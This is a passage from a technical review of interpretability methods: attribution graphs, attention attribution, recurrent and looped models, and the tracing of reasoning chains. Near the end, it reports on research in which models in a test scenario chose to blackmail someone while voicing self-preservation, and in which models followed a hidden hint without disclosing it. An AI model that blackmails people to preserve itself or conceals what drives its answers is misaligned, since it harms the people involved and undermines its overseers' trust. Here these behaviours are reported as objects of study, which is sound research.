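where the sum runs over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's. Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector it writes to layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from layer ℓ to the target. An edge is therefore an activation times a weight, as in the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, but the weight now includes routes through attention.

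The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. The feature outputs this total if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This threshold is the only nonlinearity left, but because of it, the edges don't show whether a feature acts as an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets 1 from a "Texas" feature and 1 from a "capital" feature. The edges are the same whether its threshold is 1.5, so that losing either input switches it off, or 0.5, so that losing either input only halves its output.

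### What the graphs revealed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku in a series of case studies. One traces how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses this two-step reasoning operates alongside it.

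The researchers tested the Texas step by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the graph predicted the specific new answer, not just that the output would change.

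In another case, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers tried suppressing these features and adding one for "green" at each token separately, which affected the final word only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

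Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths in Haiku for computing 36 + 59. Some estimate the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

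The published case studies are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model.

### How closely the substitute follows the model

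The hardest test replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder, omits error terms, and lets attention change. For the 18-layer model, the best transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong and easy tokens that it predicted with at least 80% confidence.

The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. In Haiku it was 21.7%, with 235 active features. Error terms make up the difference, but they have no incoming edges, so a trace ends when it reaches one. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

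Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly features influence each other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is a good result, but the comparison ignores the direction of the effects, and the researchers held attention patterns fixed during the ablations. They point out that an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the intervention use the same weights. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is bound to weaken B, so the effect on C is the more informative measurement.

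Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small change in the original model and its substitute and compared how it spread. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the size errors, because the original model rescales a disturbed residual stream and the substitute does not. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

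The interventions in the case studies are less strict tests, because the researchers usually changed several related features at once, often had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento", do not depend on the transcoder's own features, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight.

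### The cost of a short explanation

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If a node receives +3 and −1, the two inputs count as 0.75 and 0.25. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a matrix series adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes:

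B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Taking absolute values prevents strong opposing inputs from cancelling, but the influence score then does not distinguish features that promote the answer from features that oppose it.

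The next table shows the effect of pruning on the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph. Error terms and pruned nodes account for the rest. (This is a different quantity from the sum rule and from circuit completeness.)

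| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. A person could study the 27-node graph in an afternoon, but it is missing 42% of the input to the important nodes.

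The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still. The researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out parts that were necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. Grouping can also make features look more general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active for all twelve.

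A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only paths from the tokens to the output that avoid error terms. On a prompt from patent text, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. For per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Per-layer graphs have longer paths, which have more chances to pass through an error term. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Some of that reduction comes from merging features that reinforce one another, and some may come from skipping real steps, as in the network that Lange and colleagues built.

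### When attention makes the decision

Freezing attention leaves out how the model computes where to attend, which on some prompts is the most important part of the mechanism. For example, on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Haiku repeats the name after the second "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but shows no contribution from the first "Aunt", which helped an induction head find the name.

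The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the prompt, but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand that certain features were active on correct answers and affected the choice, but they could only guess how these features directed attention. They describe the graphs as essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

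Both prompts are real cases of the switch "if c then a else b", in which the graph attributes the output to the selected option but not to the condition c that selected it.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this selection. A head decides how much to attend from one position (the query) to another (the key) by calculating an attention score from the residual streams at both. Each stream is approximately a sum of features, so one can multiply out the score:

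score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for the key position, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term is a product, so it is zero if either feature is absent. Kamath and colleagues have in effect replaced single scores with scores for pairs, which can represent an AND. This makes the list of scores longer. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions.

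The researchers also had to work out which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced effects only between neighbouring layers, where each route passes through at most one head. In doing so they lost one advantage of transcoders, because contributions through the MLP layers were no longer linear and might hold only for the prompt being studied.

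For "Aunt Sally", the analysis found two stages. Attention heads first copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", using pairs of features that match a first name with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Later heads attend back from the second "Aunt", partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" stopped the model from repeating the name, which supports the second stage.

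In the multiple-choice question, the important pairs joined query-side features indicating that an answer was needed with "correct answer" features on 1945. A bias term also made the heads attend more to correct answers regardless of context. The researchers confirmed the role of the "correct answer" features by suppressing them on option B and adding them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. These features seemed to combine features for the end of the war with features for 1945 in that context. Error terms obscured the earlier steps.

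The clearest case of conditional logic came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. The "yes" and "no" graphs both traced the answer to similar features on the word "banana", so those features did not explain the difference. The difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and signals that the property is plausible, while another attends to it when the colour does not fit and signals a mismatch.

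Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The first set of heads stopped attending to "banana", the second set started attending to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers did not find clear evidence in either task that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

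The pairs explain a head's scores, but because of the softmax, the attention each position gets also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 1. "Sally" then gets 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 5, the share for "Sally" falls to 12%, although the pairs that make up its score haven't changed. The method lists pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions matter. They also left out the effect of word order, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

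Another fix is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a substitute layer with many more heads than the original, only a few of which are active for any token. Each head writes in one direction, much like a feature. The part that determines where a head attends was harder to simplify. Performance fell sharply when the researchers gave it fewer dimensions than in the original model, which suggests that where a head attends depends on several properties at once.

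OpenMOSS, a research group, has combined these layers with transcoders. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the public website Neuronpedia can now generate such attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each attention feature has its own node, with a list of the feature pairs that made it attend to a given position.

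### Features that stay off

The graphs also omit mechanisms that work by keeping a feature inactive. For example, in Haiku, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. If this happens when the model lacks the answer, the model may make one up, which helps explain some hallucinations.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +3 from the form of a question and −4 from features for a familiar name. Its total input is −1, so its activation and all its outgoing edges are zero. The graph includes only active features, so it omits both this feature and the −4 that switched it off, even though this suppression is why the model answered.

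Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and looking at features that were active for at least one of them. This works when the researcher already has a suitable contrast. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a researcher without one could ablate features one at a time and see which inactive features become active, but they had not developed this into a method.

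Explaining an inactive feature is straightforward once someone has picked it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators and breaks down a feature's preactivation instead of its activation. The preactivation is still informative below zero, so in the example this breakdown would show the +3 and the −4. Choosing which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine is difficult.

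Analyzing weights across all prompts can also miss important connections. Many of the largest weights in a transcoder connect features that are never active together, so researchers filter the weights by how often both features are active. This filter also discards the connection between two features when one reliably suppresses the other, because those features are never active together either.

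### Traces and algorithms

An attribution graph covers one prompt. In a joint review with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare it to an execution trace, the record of a program's steps on one input. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both accounts may predict the same sums, but representing the combinations separately hides the regularity that would explain them together.

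In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection, which they also apply to their own attribution graphs. They say a full explanation should be an algorithm that one can run from input to output. An attribution graph does not meet this standard, because one cannot calculate the model's output from the graph without the original model. An edge value of 2 records how much one node contributed to another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen if the first node's value doubled.

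The substitute model behind an Anthropic graph can be run, and its weights and thresholds do define such functions. But it matches the original model's output exactly on a given prompt only because it uses attention patterns and error terms copied from the original. Without them, it agreed with the original on half of the test tokens. The pruned graph that people read also omits the thresholds.

Bushnaq and colleagues try to get closer to a runnable explanation by splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and train the pieces so that only a few are needed for any input. They also require that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, including those an adversary picks to do the most damage. This rules out a trivial solution with one piece for every training example, which would reproduce all the outputs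 without explaining anything. Explanations of single prompts should then combine into an explanation of many prompts.

Researchers have applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces were interpretable, and many of those in attention layers spanned several heads. But the method offers limited protection against adversarial removals. The divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps. So it remains unclear how far the explanations can be combined. The functions that connect the pieces are also mostly unstudied.

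### Large weights that do not matter

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, shows how hard it is to read a mechanism from weights, even when the decomposition is nearly exact. In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute additively to the logits. The direct path from the token contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The correct token, "E", is not the top token for any path, but it has the highest total because all three make fairly large contributions to it. An explanation that kept only the largest contribution from each path would therefore omit "E".

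The largest output weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers call this an interference weight, a side effect of fitting many connections through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. They scored weights by how much each one affects the model's output (effectiveness) and by how much worse the predictions become without it (helpfulness). The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, and slightly harmful.

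Rewriting the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% of these weights raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, meaning the model gave the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats. The remaining weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so pruning did not make the whole model small enough to read.

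Cancellation between paths also caused confusion. One feature is active on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, nearly cancels these position effects and leaves a roughly constant amount. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that position controls the feature.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

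Transcoders add errors because they only approximate the MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building circuits from the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons mostly scored the MLP's final output, in which each coordinate mixes the effects of many neurons. Scoring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the output did.

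They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their version of integrated gradients needed. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as Ameisen and colleagues do, and also the curved part of each neuron's activation function. Llama's MLP layers also multiply pairs of numbers. Gradient times input would credit each number with the whole product, so RelP gives each of them half. This restores the sum rule, but it loses the same information as Shapley values do when they assign ½ to each input of an AND gate.

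The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to average values preserved nearly all of the preference for the correct verb, and removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of it. These measurements used the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. They could change the answer by steering these groups.

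The agreement with the Haiku study makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of transcoders. However, the two studies use different models and both freeze attention. Using neurons removes the reconstruction errors but does not explain why a head attended where it did.

### Other kinds of model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. It freezes the same parts of the model and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

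*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses attribution graphs to compare a base model with a version trained to reason. The features in these graphs represent only what the extra training changed. The edges between features include indirect effects that pass through the base model's MLP layers, but the graphs are not meant to explain what the base model computes along those paths.

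Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image over four steps. Each of their graphs explains one feature at one position in one step and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end GPU. A graph for an image feature has around 10,000 nodes, mostly because the same features recur at many positions. Merging the positions makes the graph about ten times smaller but can hide contributions that cancel across different parts of the image.

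The researchers took more care than most to avoid selecting only results that happened to work. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention succeeded. For ten of the experiments, people labelled the images without knowing which came from an intervention. Some interventions aimed to correct the model's habit of giving an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also damaged the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they tended to be active together. The graph therefore provided useful information about where to intervene that the activations alone did not.

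## Feedback in recurrent networks and generated text

An attribution graph covers one pass through a model. A transformer's pass contains no cycles, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Feedback occurs from one pass to the next when a language model generates text, from one step to the next in a recurrent network, and between repeated uses of the same layers in a looped transformer.

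### Unrolling a loop

Attribution methods work through a network in order, from inputs to output or back again. A state that depends on itself has no place in such an order. Researchers therefore unroll the loop, which means giving the state at each step its own variable. If the network updates its state h with an input u by the rule h ← f(h, u), the unrolled version is

h₁ = f(h₀, u₁), h₂ = f(h₁, u₂), h₃ = f(h₂, u₃), …

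This chain has no cycles, so the formulas for ordinary deep networks apply to it. But it can be very long. A hundred neurons running for a thousand steps produce 100,000 activations to score, and the scores do not show that h₁ and h₂ come from the same part of the network.

### A loop that amplifies

Suppose a state keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives an input of 1:

h ← 0.9h + 1

If the state starts at zero and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds an input of 1, it goes to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and eventually settles at 10. In the unrolled chain, the input from k steps ago contributes 0.9ᵏ. The latest input supplies 1, and earlier inputs supply the other 9 through the loop (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9). Ameisen and colleagues use the same kind of series to add up indirect influence. Their series always ends because their graphs have no cycles, but the series for a loop like this one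 converges only if the gain (here 0.9) is between −1 and 1.

If the gain falls to 0.8, the steady state halves from 10 to 5. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all attribute the whole state to the inputs in both cases. These scores are correct, but they don't explain why one state is twice as large as the other.

One could also score the gain as a factor, with a baseline of zero. The steady state is u/(1 − g), where u is the input and g is the gain, so the two interact and the methods no longer agree. Shapley values give 5.5 to the input and 4.5 to the gain, while integrated gradients gives about 2.6 to the input and 7.4 to the gain. One could not predict from either pair of scores that raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the state to 20.

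### A loop that remembers

A latch is a circuit that stays on after a brief signal. A single neuron can act as one:

h ← sigmoid(10(h + u − 0.5))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no input, a state that starts low stays at about 0.007, and one that starts high stays at about 0.993. One pulse of u = 1 moves the state from low to high, and it stays there after the pulse ends.

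In the high state, each trip round the loop multiplies the gradient back to the pulse by 0.071. After ten trips the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so gradient times input gives the pulse a score of practically zero, even though the state would have stayed at 0.007 without the pulse.

Integrated gradients gives the pulse the whole difference, 0.986, as the sum rule requires, but this score is hard to calculate. The latch switches on only if the pulse is stronger than about 0.493, so after ten trips around the loop, nearly all of the output's rise happens in a tiny part of the line from baseline to input. Averaging the gradient at 300 evenly spaced points would usually miss that part and give a score near zero. The user could notice the mistake because the scores would not add up to 0.986.

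Even the exact score does not show that a loop holds the state, because a transformer with an attention head that attends to the pulse at every step could have the same output and the same score for the pulse. Setting the state to zero at a single step after the pulse distinguishes the two. The latch stays off, while the transformer recovers as soon as its head attends to the pulse again.

### Causal models with cycles

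A structural causal model can also represent a loop directly, with an equation in which a variable depends on itself. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers et al., 2016) develops the theory of such models. In a model without cycles, one can calculate the variables in order, so every intervention has exactly one result. If there are cycles, the equations may have one solution, several or none, and the process may not reach a solution even when it is unique.

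| Equation | Solutions | What the unrolled process does from h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9h + 1 | 10 | approaches 10 |
| h = 2h + 1 | −1 | grows without limit: 1, 3, 7, 15 … |
| h = h + 1 | none | grows by 1 at each step |
| h = 1 − h, where h is 0 or 1 | none | alternates between 1 and 0 |
| The latch with no input | 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993 | settles at 0.007 |

An intervention can move a model from one row to another. For instance, setting the gain in the first equation to 1 leaves no solution. Bongers and colleagues therefore state conditions under which solutions exist and are unique. They call a model simple if every subset of its equations has a unique solution once the other variables are given. Simple models keep many of the convenient properties of models without cycles, including well-defined results for every intervention.

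The latch is not simple, because its state without any input would depend on its starting state. The unrolled chain includes that starting state, but the equation omits it. A cyclic model therefore suits a system that always settles into the same state, while a network that stores information in its state needs the unrolled chain.

### What earlier work on recurrent networks found

Before transformers, many language systems used LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much the state keeps, takes in and passes on. In 2017, Leila Arras and colleagues extended relevance propagation to unrolled LSTMs. Where a gate multiplies a signal, their rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The method picked out plausible positive and negative words in film reviews, but it again assigns no relevance to the condition, since the gate plays the role of c in "if c then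 a else b".

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied the loop itself by searching trained networks for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. They approximated the network near each one by a linear system. One of their networks was trained to store the most recent pulse on each of three channels. It worked much like three latches because it had a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations.

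Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the same approach in 2019 on networks that classify reviews, and found a line of approximately fixed points. Positive words push the state one way along the line, negative words push it the other way, and the state stays roughly in place between words. Such a network adds up its evidence, so a linear attribution over words should describe it well, but the researchers had to analyze the loop to discover this.

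Some current language models again have recurrent layers alongside attention. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces scores through both. It runs the model on the full prompt and on a version with the chosen tokens masked, keeps the response the same, and measures the difference in the response's log-probability. It then carries this difference back through each operation using secant slopes, the change in the operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the latch, the secant slope is close to 1 on every trip round the loop, so two runs would be enough to give the pulse its full 0.986.

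When two changing quantities multiply each other, such as a gate and a stored value, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. It therefore solves the vanishing gradient problem but, like Shapley values, still merges interactions. On Qwen3.5-9B, which has both kinds of layer, it did better than the earlier method FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

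### Looped language models

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 256 maths problems, running each model for 128 loops and measuring how far its earlier states were from the final one. The states settled quickly in Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama to which other researchers had added a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

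In the models that settle, each layer of the block approaches its own fixed point, so the residual stream repeats the same cycle on every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that the attention patterns must settle too, because a small change in the state can produce only a proportionally small change in the pattern. Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they would use much the same recorded patterns for every late loop.

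Stability seems to depend largely on input injection, which feeds the original input back into the block at every loop, like the constant 1 in the amplifying example. Among 12-layer models with random weights, every design without input injection was unstable. For models that do not normalise the residual stream itself, the researchers write the update as a matrix A times the state, plus a term for the input and a nonlinear remainder. The spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, corresponds to the gain. It was 0.48 for the looped Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 for two similar models. A one-number loop with a gain of 0.48 would multiply its input by 1.9, but this is only an analogy because it ignores the nonlinear remainder, where interactions occur.

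Once a model has settled at a fixed point, one can calculate slopes from that point alone, without unrolling. In the amplifying example, the slope is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this property to save computation, and describes a second model that predicts the fixed point without running the loops. The two models would reach nearly the same state through different computations, so an attribution based on that state could not distinguish them. Researchers disagree about whether looped models should learn fixed points.

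Unrolling makes it possible to see at which step something affected the output. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, do this for the influence of training examples instead of inputs. They build on TracIn, an older method that multiplies the gradient from a training example by the gradient from a test example to get one score for the whole computation. In a looped model, the gradient for the shared weights is a sum with one term per loop, so they can divide the score among the loops, and the parts add up exactly to the original. If a training example contributes +3 in the early loops and −3 in the late ones, its TracIn score is zero, but the divided score shows both effects. With input injection, one could split an input's gradient in the same way.

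### Features that reinforce each other across layers

A single forward pass through a transformer can resemble an unrolled loop, even though it contains no cycle. For example, a feature in one layer can activate a second feature in the next layer, which activates a near-copy of the first feature in the layer after that.

Ameisen and colleagues found mutual reinforcement between features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". In a graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The graph also contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges the features on that path into features in the first layer, and its graph shows no mutual reinforcement.

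The merged graph is shorter and easier to read, and it may lose little. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks what earlier layers wrote, so a model may have to keep amplifying "Copenhagen" just to keep it usable. But if Denmark features also support Copenhagen features, the merged graph has the wrong causal structure. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model has this chain or only the per-layer transcoders do. One could test this by suppressing "Denmark" in the middle layers of the original model and checking whether "Copenhagen" weakens in later layers.

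### Following an answer back through the reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so most of the prompt's influence on the answer can pass through the model's own text. Suppose an attribution method assigns 90% of an answer's score to a reasoning step and 10% to a fact in the prompt, and that the reasoning step came entirely from that fact. Tracing the answer back only one step gives the fact a score of 0.1. Including the path through the reasoning step gives it 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

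Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through generated text with a graph that links each generated token to the prompt and to all earlier generated tokens. This improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. The influences on each token are nonnegative and sum to 1, which makes them easy to multiply along a path but means the graph cannot represent a token that made the answer less likely.

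Pan and colleagues (2026) introduced FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They explain that existing tools tend to credit the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input, and they found that tracing importance back through that reasoning even once made scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that a limited number of such steps still gives too little credit to images in the prompt. Its method adds up all direct and indirect paths.

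Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every reasoning step's effect on every later one. They remove one step at a time, measure how the log-probabilities of the later steps change, and fit a linear equation for each:

log-probability of step t = constant + the sum of the scores of the earlier steps that are present

They tested the scores on four models and five datasets by removing the highest-ranked steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing steps in the order given by the scores lowered the log-probability of later steps by 3% to 19% more, depending on the model, than removing them in the order given by the better version of a rival masking method.

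Wei and colleagues name the linear equation as a limitation, which redundant steps illustrate. If a trace states a result twice and either copy is enough, removing one copy changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. If the researchers also remove both together, the best linear fit gives each copy ½. Two steps that are both necessary would get 1 each from single removals, but they also get ½ each once the double removal is included. Adding the double removal therefore gives redundant steps (an OR) and jointly necessary steps (an AND) the same scores, as Shapley values do.

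### Sentences that steer what comes next

All of these methods keep the generated text fixed. They can show how much a step raises the probability of the words that followed, but not what the model would have generated without it. To find that out, researchers have to remove the step and let the model generate the rest again.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. From each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. Among the latter, they selected those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The importance of the original sentence is then

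D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, had the largest effects. In an older test, where researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations mattered most. A calculation can change what the model would answer at that moment even though an earlier plan had already made the calculation almost certain.

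One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model's reasoning was leading to 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The forced-answer test did not show this rise because the model had not yet carried out the plan.

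Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, with the text held fixed, to isolate its direct effect on each later sentence. These effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is noise, but resampling also measures total effects rather than direct ones, and the two can differ greatly, as in the amplifying loop, where the direct contribution was 1 and the total was 10.

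A reasoning trace may reach a point after which it can no longer change the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. The model often moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps did not change it. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. This looks much like a latch, though the study measured the answer's stability and not the mechanism that keeps it stable.

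### Removed steps that come back

A model can also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a test scenario where models blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. For each sentence, they kept resampling until its content no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. The sentence's resilience is the number of interventions this takes.

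Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had rated all sentence types roughly equally important in this scenario because it counted traces in which the idea had returned. Backup heads cause the same problem for ablation, but here the repair occurs in the model's text, where researchers can read it.

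Handwritten edits had little effect on the outcome. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point with the intended meaning worked much better, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that unnatural edits trigger error correction. If so, a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the idea it expresses does not matter.

They also studied what happens when the original cause is gone. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first part of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text preserved the hint's influence, much as the latch keeps the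 effect of a pulse, but the influence built up gradually. An attribution on the new prompt could not trace the answer to the hint, because that prompt did not contain it.

A word can also influence later reasoning when the text immediately after it stays the same. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied the first word of the reasoning in three models. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First". They changed only this word, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. In the smallest model, replacing a word associated with long reasoning with "To" cut the remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

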